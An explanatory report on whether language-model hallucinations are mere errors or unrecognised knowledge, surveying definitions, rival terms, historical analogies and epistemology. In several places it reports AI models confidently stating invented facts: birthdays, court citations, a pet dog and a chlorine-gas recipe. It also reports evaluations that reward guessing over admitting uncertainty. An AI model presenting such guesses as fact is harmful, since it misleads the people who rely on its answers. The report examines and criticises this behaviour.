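# Are language-model hallucinations errors or unrecognised knowledge?

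## What counts as a hallucination

In AI research, a hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact even though it is false or nothing in the model's training text or the sources it was given supports it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three were wrong. Even a reader who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two were wrong, because the dates differed.

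Some writers argue that part of the output people call hallucination is correct, and that readers reject it because they don't understand it. Three incompatible dates give that argument little support, though other output might give it more. Whether the argument is even possible depends on how "hallucination" is defined, and researchers do not agree on a definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that Maleki and colleagues surveyed definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases in 2024 and found no consistent usage.

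### How a model arrives at a date

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers start with a network whose weights, or numerical settings, are random. The network predicts the next token in a passage of existing text, and when it is wrong, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly towards values that would have got it right. After trillions of tokens the predictions are often good, but they are still guesses, as the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* points out. For example, anyone can tell that a surname comes after "I went out with my friend Mr." but not which surname. Developers then train the network further, often on human ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions helpfully. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026) explains both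 stages plainly.

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model can therefore answer the same question differently on different attempts, as it did with the birthday.

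This loop does not include looking up facts, unless the developers have connected the model to a search engine or some other tool. The model relies on patterns, and some facts don't follow any. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the OpenAI paper, notes that a system trained on flawless text should spell correctly but may still invent a date after the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" if that text doesn't include his birthday. Spelling follows rules that the network can learn, but a birthday is arbitrary, so learning it depends on how often it appears in the training text. The paper develops this observation into a statistical theory of how often such errors must occur. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many documents. They produce it by the same procedure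 that produced 3 July for Kalai, and the two answers read equally fluently.

### False, or merely unsupported

Many definitions require a hallucination to be false. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, count any false information that a language model outputs, plausible or not. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count a falsehood only if the model states it without expressing doubt, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered "I am not sure, but maybe 3 July", they would have classed the answer as expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35 per cent defined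 the word as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty.

An older group of definitions is based on whether a source supports the output. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summarisation then applied it to any statement in a summary that the original document does not support, even a true one. Chatbots often have no source document, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or with what the user supplied. It treats factual correctness as a separate matter.

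Bang and colleagues use two examples to distinguish hallucinations from false answers. In the first, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris hosted the 2024 Games, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a model receives a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, it answers Paris. They count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris did host the Games.

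Bang and colleagues separate consistency with the training data from factual correctness for a practical reason. Testing factual correctness requires an outside authority on the facts, which is sometimes hard to find and sometimes controversial, while testing consistency with the training data does not. This advantage is limited because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore build their questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

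Suppose a fourth attempt at Kalai's birthday had given the correct autumn date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes of a similar case that a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If hallucinations are falsehoods, none can be correct, so the fourth answer isn't one. If they are unsupported statements, and the date appeared nowhere in the training text, the fourth answer is a hallucination like the other three, but true.

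Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, call this case "procedural hallucination" and define it with a formula. Let D be the set of all true statements about the world, and X the part of D that the training data contain. A response is a procedural hallucination when every statement s in it belongs to D and no item x in X supports s. Li and colleagues regard the correctness of such a response as coincidence. Taken literally, the formula is too broad. It considers training items one at a time, so a conclusion that follows from two items together but from neither alone would count as a hallucination, however sound the reasoning. Many real discoveries have that form. The paper's wording is more careful than its formula, since it refers to flawed reasoning or a missing basis in evidence.

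Calling a hallucination correct therefore doesn't show that the model has unrecognised knowledge. If a hallucination is any unsupported output, some hallucinations are correct, such as a date the model guessed right, but a lucky guess isn't knowledge. If a hallucination has to be false, anyone who says that some are correct must be making the stronger claim that people have judged true output to be false. Choosing a definition can't settle whether that claim is true.

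Kalai and colleagues can mostly ignore the difference because they assume training data without errors, which means a false statement is never supported. But an unsupported statement can still be true, as with the lucky date, and the whole dispute about correct hallucinations concerns statements of this kind.

Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions by defining hallucination relative to a reference world. Whoever runs a test must name that world, which might be a document, a database or the real world, and must say which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown relative to that world, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. In their example, a user supplies the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which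 is true of the real world but false relative to the passage. The scheme marks claims that nobody can yet check as "unknown". That seems the right starting point for any output that might be beyond its readers' knowledge, and many evaluations have no such category.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Researchers commonly divide hallucinations by how they relate to a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source can neither confirm nor refute. *Chinese Chat Room* (Šekrst, 2024) gives an example of each. If the source dates the *Mona Lisa* to 1503 and the model gives 1815, the hallucination is intrinsic. If the model adds that Leonardo liked long walks, the hallucination is extrinsic, though the claim may well be true.

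The division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from work on systems that always had a source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Later authors define extrinsic hallucination differently. Bang and colleagues use the term for output that is inconsistent with the training data. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, so the statement about Leonardo's walks would no longer count unless it were false. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. The three birthdays are extrinsic because nothing in the question contradicts them. If some hallucinations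 are true, they are more likely to be unverifiable additions like the one about Leonardo.

### Confabulation, bullshit and guessing

Many writers dislike the word "hallucination", and Osler (2025) collects their complaints in *Hallucinating with AI*. In medicine, a hallucination is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. The word also implies that the software has a human mind. Some critics object that it makes plain errors sound like amusing quirks.

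"Confabulation" comes from clinical work on patients with memory loss, who fill the gaps with invented stories without intending to deceive anyone. Its defenders like the term because it attributes false answers to missing information, as in the birthday example, which the model replaces with something plausible. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* identifies confabulation by answers that are arbitrary and conflict from one sample to the next, as the three dates do.

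Kim and colleagues call an error a hallucination only if it survives every rewording of the question. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", by analogy with people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. The test needs only about ten paraphrases, but a model can give the right answer by luck. Ten independent random dates would include Kalai's real birthday about 3 per cent of the time, and the model would then wrongly be counted as knowing it.

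The case for the term "bullshit" rests on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of the bullshitter as someone indifferent to whether a statement is true. Proponents argue that a system that produces statistically probable text does not assess truth at all. On this view, a model's correct answers are bullshit too, so the word describes how the model works and does not distinguish correct answers from errors. Osler reports a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who observe that "bullshit" is as much a human metaphor as the word it is meant to replace. They do not object to metaphor itself and think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are more apt.

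Astral Codex Ten prefers the term "guess", because "hallucination" makes the failure look mad or incomprehensible when it resembles something most people did at school. Pupils who do not know the answer to a multiple-choice question fill in a bubble anyway, because a blank scores nothing. Training likewise favours the best available guess over no answer. "Guess" also suits the present question because people understand that a guess can be right and that a right guess deserves little credit.

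### True or false, understood or not

The argument that some hallucinations exceed human understanding combines the question of whether an output is true with the separate question of whether people can understand it.

| | People can understand it | People cannot understand it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "There are two Ds in LADDER" | A valid formal proof too long and intricate for any mathematician to follow |
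| False | A citation of a court case that never took place | An equally long "proof" in which one step does not follow |

"Understand" is ambiguous here. A person can understand what a sentence asserts without seeing why it is true, and a one-line theorem may have a proof that nobody can follow. A much stronger claim would be that some true statements use concepts no human could form. Both entries in the right-hand column are examples of the weaker claim. They look the same to a baffled reader, who therefore can't tell which row an output belongs in. A proof checker, a program that tests each step mechanically, could tell them apart.

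The best-known hallucinations belong in the lower-left cell. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York attorney used ChatGPT for legal research, and the federal judge discovered that the brief contained invented citations and quotations. The judge could understand the citations, but the cases did not exist. Kalai's three birthdays belong in the same cell. So do the answers three chatbots gave when Kalai and colleagues asked what "PGGB" stands for, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", which sounds technical but is wrong.

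The table leaves out senseless output because it asserts nothing that could be true or false. Older language models produced a lot of it. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word based only on the previous two. After writing "She lost it and was completely out of", it no longer had access to "She" and could as easily continue with "his mind" as with "her mind". *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that errors in such systems were easier to spot than the fluent errors of modern ones. Kalai and colleagues leave nonsense out of their main analysis because, they say, the best current models rarely generate it. They show that their central result still holds when they add nonsense as a third category beside valid and erroneous text.

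The 2022 survey's widely quoted definition of hallucination covers content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful" to its source, so it includes both a garbled string and an invented court case. People object to these for different reasons. With the court case, the reader understood the sentence, looked for the case and found that there was none, so appealing to the limits of human understanding doesn't answer the objection. The complaint about the garbled string is that no one can make sense of it. It may be gibberish that carries no information about its supposed subject for any reader, human or machine, or it may be in a notation that this reader has never learned.

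## The argument that some hallucinations are unrecognised knowledge

*AI Slop or Superintelligence?*, an undated Substack essay, argues that people are too quick to dismiss writing they can't follow as gibberish. It discusses "AI slop", the long-winded, abstract prose that many readers consider word salad, and suggests that much of it comes from an intelligence too advanced for its readers to follow. This report uses "the unrecognised-knowledge claim" for the broader idea that some outputs labelled hallucinations are correct but beyond human comprehension.

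The essay describes three ways in which sound reasoning can look like nonsense. First, the speaker may leave out steps. A biologist who told an audience in 1850 that humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor would have sounded absurd to people who didn't know the evidence from fossils and anatomy. Second, the speaker may compress too much. An urban planner could easily read the essay's example, a sentence about gentrification full of phrases like "displacement cascades", but explaining it to anyone else takes several paragraphs. Third, the speaker may need new words. A physician in the 1600s who blamed a "virus" would have baffled a colleague who had never noticed that people who visit the sick often fall ill.

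The essay then imagines a larger AI version of each example. An AI system might reason through correlations among so many variables that nobody could hold the intermediate steps in mind. It might combine biology, computing and economic history in one sentence, or use ordinary words for patterns that no one has noticed. But the speakers in the essay's examples are all human. The essay doesn't quote any AI output that readers called slop and that later turned out to mean something, although one such case would have helped its argument more than all the human examples.

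A second essay compares hallucinations to genetic mutations. Its author, who claims no expertise in AI, writes that most copying errors in DNA are useless or harmful, but that nothing would evolve without them. Similarly, the author argues, a model that never strayed from established facts could never get beyond them. The author imagines a model stating, before Einstein, that gravity is the curvature of spacetime, and says people would have called it a hallucination. LessWrong, an online forum, automatically rejected the essay under a rule against text that relies on a language model. The author says that the English is a machine translation. The rejection concerned how the author wrote the text, so it doesn't count against the argument.

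The best-known statement of the idea is a tweet by Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI. He wrote that language models don't hallucinate and are "just windows into alternate realities in the latent space", which is the compressed internal form in which a model represents its data. He added, "Just broaden your minds." Futurism's *LLMs don't hallucinate*, which reported the tweet, objected that nobody can excuse an error-filled biography by saying that it describes who its subject is in the latent space. Taken literally, the tweet supports the critics, since statements that are true only in an alternate reality are still errors.

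### Academic versions

Two informal essays and a tweet are weak support for a claim about knowledge. Researchers have made the argument more carefully, though most claim less. Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025), in *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, trained a small language model on 5,000 examples of surreal writing, such as a description of how a supernova tastes, for use in fiction and mixed-reality art. They remark in passing that hallucinations may, on rare occasions, "represent heretofore unrecognized facts", but give no example. Their ten test users talked about whether the output gave them ideas, which has little to do with whether it was true.

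*Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (2025), a review, comes closer to the claim. It suggests that some "incorrect" answers may reflect nuances in the training data that human reviewers miss, and adds that other researchers have challenged this. It cites one work for each side, but both are about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "dog" and "cat". The supporting work is a Wired article by Louise Matsakis about adversarial examples, images that someone has altered to make a classifier mislabel them, often so slightly that people see no change. MIT News quotes Matsakis's view that the algorithms are not hallucinating but "seeing something that people don't". That may be right about photographs, but the review gives no evidence that it also applies to sentences.

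The philosopher Cameron Buckner, writing in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, makes the strongest case that networks detect things people can't. He argues that they may pick up features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans", and that this could explain their success at the board game Go and at predicting how proteins fold. He also warns that some of these features may be artifacts, patterns created by the network's own processing, like lens flare in a photograph. An artifact can help prediction and still mislead anyone who thinks it belongs to the thing being studied. Buckner can take inscrutable features seriously because outsiders can measure how well the networks predict, but nobody has comparable measurements for the prose that *AI Slop* defends.

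In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise what they call a provocative possibility, that some AI discoveries in physics might rest on new mathematics that AI systems could communicate to one another but not explain to people. They mention experiments in which cooperating programs drifted from ordinary language into their own signalling systems. If something similar happened in physics, they write, a central problem would be recognising that anyone had made a discovery. They suggest measuring how much the new structure compresses or simplifies what it predicts, but hold that physics still needs explicit theories that a test could refute.

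### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the argument out in full. A fair reconstruction is:

1. Models may detect patterns that people cannot detect.
2. A statement of such a pattern would look wrong or senseless to people.
3. Some model output looks wrong or senseless to people.
4. Therefore, some of that output may state such patterns.

Nobody disputes the third premise. The first has support for images. Shibani Santurkar, one of the MIT researchers, told Wired that people "don't see these things that are really predictive", according to MIT News. The second is weaker than it looks, because a pattern that no person could have found may still be easy to state. Even if only a computer could have extracted it from the records, "Patients with this gene variant do badly on this drug" is a plain sentence. Readers might think it unfounded, but they would understand it and could test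 it in a trial.

Even if all three premises are true, the word "may" in the conclusion needs care, because people draw conclusions of three different strengths from this argument. The weakest is that some hallucinations could be unrecognised knowledge. A stronger one is that some are. The strongest is that enough of them are that people should treat hallucinations differently, for instance by no longer training models to avoid them.

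The premises support only the weakest conclusion. Unrecognised knowledge might look like nonsense, but errors and gibberish also look wrong or senseless. Measles causes a rash, yet a doctor who sees a rash can't conclude that the child has measles, because many other conditions cause one. The probability of measles depends on how common each condition is, and the argument includes no such figures for hallucinations. Its premises could all be true even if every hallucination were a mistake, because models might detect hidden patterns and use them to classify images without ever putting one into words.

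Some output looks strange because it is wrong. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* on whether AI can make Einstein-style breakthroughs, describes an experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws and looked for the law of gravity in what it had learned. The model produced a different law for each system, and every one contained errors. These laws would have been unfamiliar to a physicist, and anyone who took unfamiliarity as a sign of deep insight would have been misled by all of them.

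To show that unrecognised knowledge occurs, defenders of this argument would need at least one output that people dismissed and independent evidence later confirmed, with some reason to think it was more than a lucky guess. They would also need a rate to show that it occurs often. *Valuable Hallucinations* (Chen and Wang, 2025) gives a rate for hallucinations that are not true now but could be made true, which it calls valuable. Chen and Wang put 450 questions to the Chinese model Qwen2.5, judged 124 of the answers to be hallucinations, and classed 8 of those as valuable. By that definition, none of the eight was a truth that readers had failed to recognise. One example is the model's account of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, which do not exist but which, they suggest, might inspire research.

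Chen and Wang also report that asking the model to explain its reasoning and state its confidence raised the share of hallucinations that were valuable from 6.45 to 7.92 per cent. The share rose because the total number of hallucinations fell from 124 to 101, while the number of valuable ones stayed at 8. If anything, this suggests that developers can reduce hallucinations without losing the useful ones, though eight cases are too few to settle it.

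*AI Slop* moves from the weakest conclusion to nearly the strongest without new evidence. It begins by asking "what if" the incoherence reflects an intelligence gap, and ends by stating that much of what people call slop "is a direct manifestation" of missing steps, compression and new vocabulary. It also says that a superior intelligence's output would look to us exactly as AI slop looks now. But an old trigram model's output would look the same, and its unexplained leaps had nothing to do with superior intelligence.

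### Semmelweis and the death rates

The main historical example in *AI Slop* is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at a Vienna maternity clinic in the 1840s. He concluded that doctors were carrying something on their hands that killed women after childbirth, but much of the medical establishment rejected the idea. According to the essay, his colleagues couldn't see how unwashed hands could lead to fatal disease because germ theory did not exist yet.

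The essay mentions only in passing that handwashing sharply reduced deaths. In April 1847, about 18 per cent of the mothers in Semmelweis's clinic died. In mid-May he made doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in June about 2 per cent died. Those figures would have been a good reason to wash even without germ theory or any other explanation. Semmelweis's own explanation was partly wrong, since he blamed decaying organic matter rather than living microbes.

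The Semmelweis case supports part of what defenders say, because it shows that a claim can be right, and can save lives, before anyone has the concepts to explain it. But Semmelweis had evidence that did not depend on his colleagues following his reasoning, and an invented court case comes with none.

### Relativity before Einstein

The imagined model that states general relativity too early is a harder case, because its statement would be true. Something similar happened in 1870, when the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford proposed that matter and its motion are variations in the curvature of space. Clifford had no equations for calculating an orbit or the path of a light ray, so physicists couldn't test his proposal.

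Einstein's 1915 theory had equations. They accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers for more than half a century, and they predicted how far the sun should bend starlight, which British astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919. Clifford's idea, by contrast, was a conjecture, put forward for testing but not yet supported. A model that said only that gravity is curvature would have been in Clifford's position. General relativity also didn't strike the experts of its day as senseless, and the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations in the same month as Einstein.

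Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed turning the thought experiment into a real one. The question, as the programmer Simon Willison quotes it, is whether a model trained up to 1911 could "independently discover General Relativity". 张 reports that an independent researcher has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. The researcher gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. In one answer, the model wrote that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905. Most of its other answers failed, often because it imitated the wording of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

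People today can pick out the sentence about pulses because they already know about light quanta. A reader in 1900 with the same pile of answers would have had to work out what each one implied and then test it. The example gives defenders some real support, because a fragment of truth did turn up among the failures and a reader of the time could easily have missed it, but it is still only a suggestive phrase. For any such example, the training data also needs checking for text written after the cutoff date. Another team trained a model on text dated before 1931 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, a sign that later material had slipped in. This can happen because dates in historical archives are not always reliable.

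Some critics argue that models can't make discoveries of Einstein's kind at all. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, points out that Einstein had too little data to infer his principles from observations, and that nobody can deduce first principles, because deduction starts from them. Einstein therefore had to invent an explanation, a step philosophers call abduction, and Zahavy argues that language models are structurally incapable of it. An opinion piece from Mind Matters (2025) similarly argues that, beyond established knowledge, people look for the truth while a model produces whatever best fits the patterns in its training text.

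These arguments probably claim too much. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result real conceptual progress, though he added that it combined ideas already in the literature. The case against the Einstein analogy doesn't depend on any limit to what models can do. Mathematicians accept a disproof because they can check it, as astronomers could check Einstein's figures, but a bare hallucination comes with nothing comparable to check.

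### Mutation without selection

Mutations and hallucinations both arise without regard to whether the result will be any good, but evolution also needs selection. Organisms with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, whether or not anybody understands the mutation. When a chatbot hallucinates, often only the reader can reject the output before it is used. If the output is beyond the reader's understanding, as it is on the unrecognised-knowledge view, the reader is badly placed to select the good outputs.

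Oliver Bown, in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, describes creativity as a search that requires both generating ideas and evaluating them. His example is a supermarket app that invented recipes from the ingredients in customers' baskets. It recommended one, "aromatic water mix", as a refreshing drink, but the mixture would have produced chlorine gas. The recipe was novel, but the app had no step to catch the danger before a customer read it. False output is less of a problem in art. O'Reilly's *AI Hallucinations* raises the question of what would happen if developers optimised a model for better hallucinations, which need not be true in a story or a painting.

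Rodríguez Álvarez (2026), in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, built a system that adds the missing selection step. One model proposes speculative hypotheses, a second criticises them using web searches, and a third filters the criticism before the next round. After eight rounds, a final evaluation rates the remaining hypotheses. Rodríguez Álvarez compared this system with five simpler methods across 180 runs on two problems: desalinating water and resolving parliamentary deadlock. Simply asking a model for ideas was among the weakest methods on most measures. The full system did not generally beat the much simpler method of having the model revise its own answer. An AI model rated how feasible the ideas were, and nobody tested them in practice, so the study can't show that any of them were correct. Rodríguez Álvarez concludes that speculation gains value only when it is constrained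 and evaluated.

The mutation essay partly accepts this. It calls for allowing hallucinations in a safe setting where people test them. It also proposes building two identical systems, suppressing hallucination in only one, and comparing how well they solve new problems after a year. The essay expects the hallucinating system to do better but admits that this is an assumption. The experiment is reasonable, but if that system did do better, its success would be partly due to the testing, and the outputs that failed the tests would still be errors.

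### When people ignore the evidence

Defenders have a good reply to the point about evidence. Doctors rejected Semmelweis even though he had the death rates. If experts can ignore figures that plain, their calling something a hallucination doesn't prove it false. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) gives this reply some support, since it describes "hallucination" as a subjective judgement that a person makes after the fact and says there is "no algorithm for truth".

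That is a fair criticism of how people judge, especially in tests that lack the "unknown" verdict Liu and colleagues allow, but it doesn't show that any particular hallucination is correct. Doctors could ignore Semmelweis's figures, but later doctors could go back to them. Without those figures, nobody today could tell Semmelweis from the many other people whose ideas experts rejected at the time.

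Most people whom experts rightly dismissed are forgotten, which makes the historical analogies look stronger than they are. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or attempts to square the circle, because it had received so many. The inventors could have complained, as Semmelweis did, that the experts refused to look. But their machines could not have worked, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass.

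If people are poor judges of strange claims, the best remedy is a test that doesn't depend on whether they find the claim plausible. Semmelweis's colleagues could have tested his claim without believing it, by washing their hands for a month and counting the deaths.

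## Why a true guess is not yet knowledge

If a hallucination is any unsupported output, some hallucinations are true, but they may still not be knowledge. If 365 people each guessed Kalai's birthday at random, about one would get it right, and that person would know no more about Kalai than the others. The same goes for a model that happens to generate the right date.

### A library that contains every truth

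In his 1941 story *The Library of Babel*, the Argentine writer Borges took guessing to its limit by imagining a library in which every book has 410 pages, with 40 lines to a page and about 80 characters to a line. The books use 25 symbols: 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. No two books are the same, and a librarian works out that the shelves hold every possible combination. At 80 characters to a line, each book has 410 × 40 × 80 = 1,312,000 characters, so there are 25 to the power of 1,312,000 books, a number with more than 1.8 million digits. In a comparison that American Scientist attributes to the mathematician William Goldbloom Bloch, the universe packed solid with books would hold about 10⁸⁴ of them, a number with only 85 digits.

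The library contains every truth and every falsehood that fits into 410 pages. It holds the true story of the reader's death among countless false ones, and a faithful catalogue of itself among thousands of false ones, along with a demonstration that the faithful catalogue is wrong. The librarians are overjoyed when they learn this. Many set off to find the books that vindicate their own lives, but the narrator says the chance of success "can be computed as zero".

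Even a librarian who picked up an accurate book couldn't rely on it. The library holds about 31 million other books that differ from it by a single character. Changing one letter turns "now safe" into "not safe", and nothing in either book shows which is right.

Borges's library contains every possible book but doesn't select any of them. In information theory, picking one item out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking a birthday out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, and picking one of Borges's books takes about 6.1 million, exactly as many as writing the book out symbol by symbol. Directions to the right book would therefore be as long as the book, and anyone who had them wouldn't need the library.

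The writer and coder Jonathan Basile has built a digital version of Borges's Library of Babel. According to Popular Science's *Explore an Infinite Library from Home*, an algorithm generates each page of 3,200 characters from its page number. Visitors can find any page by typing in its text, but to do that they must already have the text.

A language model is much better than the Library of Babel because training has already ruled out a great many strings. When asked for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave a date rather than random letters. For a famous person, it would probably have given the right date. For Kalai, training had narrowed the answer only to the days of the year. Picking the right day takes another 8.5 bits of information, and that was the information the user wanted. A fluent answer in the right format shows that the model has learned what birthdays look like, but it isn't evidence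 that this date is correct.

Borges's narrator also thinks that no book in the library is absolute nonsense, since even "dhcmrlchtdj" must have a terrible meaning in some secret language. The same argument is a poor defence of unreadable AI prose, because a reader who can invent the language after seeing the string can make it mean anything. The meaning then comes entirely from the reader's choice of language.

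### Justified true belief

Philosophers have long tried to say what knowledge requires beyond truth. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, sets out a common definition, which he traces tentatively to Plato. A person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

If knowledge is justified true belief, a model's lucky guess, such as a correct birthday, isn't knowledge. The guess is true, but the model has nothing to support it, so it isn't justified. This holds whether or not models have beliefs, which is disputed.

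Suppose a chatbot has answered hundreds of a user's questions correctly, then guesses Kalai's birthday and happens to get it right. The user believes the date, the date is true, and the chatbot's record seems a decent reason to believe it. Yet the user doesn't seem to know Kalai's birthday, because a different random draw could have produced a wrong date, such as 3 July, and the user would have believed it just as firmly.

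Gettier's paper became famous for cases of this kind. In one, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford, since Jones has always owned one and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and forms the belief "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona". He is justified in believing this because it follows from his justified belief about Jones. In fact, Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, since his evidence is about Jones's car and the belief is true because of where Brown is.

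The chatbot's user resembles Smith. The chatbot's record gives the user reason to assume that it has some basis for what it says about Kalai. That assumption is false, as Smith's belief about the Ford was, and the date is right for an unrelated reason. A user who knows that models invent birthdays lacks even that justification.

### Reliabilism

Reliabilism, a theory developed by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman, is more favourable to machines. On this view, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons. Someone who predicts rain from an aching knee, and is right nine times out of ten, could know that rain is coming without knowing why the method works. Anyone who defends the idea of unrecognised knowledge should probably prefer reliabilism, because it allows for knowledge that nobody can explain.

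Goldman's reliabilism still requires a process with a good rate of success, and the rate depends on how one describes the process. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, Thagard (2026) cites estimates of ChatGPT's error rate that run from about 3 per cent to 20 per cent. Goldman never set a cutoff, but Thagard thinks that 3 per cent is pretty good and 20 per cent is too unreliable. These figures average over easy and hard questions. A correctly guessed birthday may come from a process that is right 97 times out of 100 if we describe the process as "ChatGPT answers a question", but only about once in 365 if we describe it as "a model picks a date that it never learned".

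Philosophers call this the generality problem and have not agreed on a solution. In the birthday case, though, the narrower description seems clearly better. Anyone betting on the answer would want to know that the model had never learned the date, and would ignore how well it answers questions about capital cities.

Defenders of the view that hallucinations are unrecognised knowledge could appeal to reliabilism. If a model's strange statements on some subject turned out to be right far more often than chance, they would come from a reliable process, and they might be knowledge even if no one understood them. Showing this would take a record of the model's statements on that subject, including the wrong ones, because a single striking success could be the one lucky guess in 365.

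### Whose knowledge would it be?

A reader who dismisses an output as nonsense doesn't believe it, so on either account the reader doesn't know it. If the output is unrecognised knowledge, the model must be the one that knows it.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models don't have knowledge in the full sense. Hila's example is transfinite numbers, which mathematicians use to compare infinite sets. Someone can accept on trust that these numbers exist, but only someone who understands the proof can justify the belief. Hila calls knowledge with this kind of justification reflective, and argues that models lack it because they can't access the reasons their statements are well founded. They may have what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes without a grasp of the reasons. On this view, models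 reliably transmit what people have already justified. They can also detect new patterns, but a person has to work out whether a pattern is a sound hypothesis or noise before it counts as knowledge.

Thagard is more willing to credit models with knowledge. He considers six reasons for denying that they know anything: they lack representations of the world, make many mistakes, learn from unreliable sources, spread misinformation, can't correct themselves and aren't conscious. He replies that people make mistakes too, and that a politician who says thousands of false things still knows plenty about his own family. He adds that people use much of their knowledge, such as how to skate, without being conscious of it. He answers the objection that models contain no sentences that could be beliefs by arguing that brains don't store knowledge as sentences either. He concludes that ChatGPT is "at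 least somewhat capable of knowledge".

The two also disagree about training data. Hila holds that a model's knowledge is only as good as the text it learned from. Thagard suspects that training can do better, because the many documents that name Ottawa as Canada's capital will outweigh a stray one that names Toronto. A model can probably both avoid repeating an error in its data and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, invent a birthday after training on text with no errors.

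Hila's view of models as transmitters now looks too narrow. The AI system's disproof of Erdős's conjecture, for instance, was new. But mathematicians accepted the disproof because they could check it, so Hila's demand for validation is harder to dismiss.

Settling this dispute wouldn't settle whether a particular hallucination is knowledge, because a model, like a person, can know some things and be merely lucky about others. Thagard asked ChatGPT 4 to summarise his philosophy and describe how having a pet had affected it. The summary was good, but the model invented a dog and described its supposed influence. Even if the model knew Thagard's philosophy, it was guessing about the dog. If he had owned a dog just like it, the model's claim would have been true but still a guess.

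That leaves the possibility that the knowledge belongs to nobody. The philosopher of science Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, argued that scientific knowledge doesn't need a knower. He imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms to fifty decimal places. The books go to libraries, where nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure still contains objective knowledge, provided that somebody could in principle decipher it, even if that somebody is a visitor from space who finds the books after humanity has died out.

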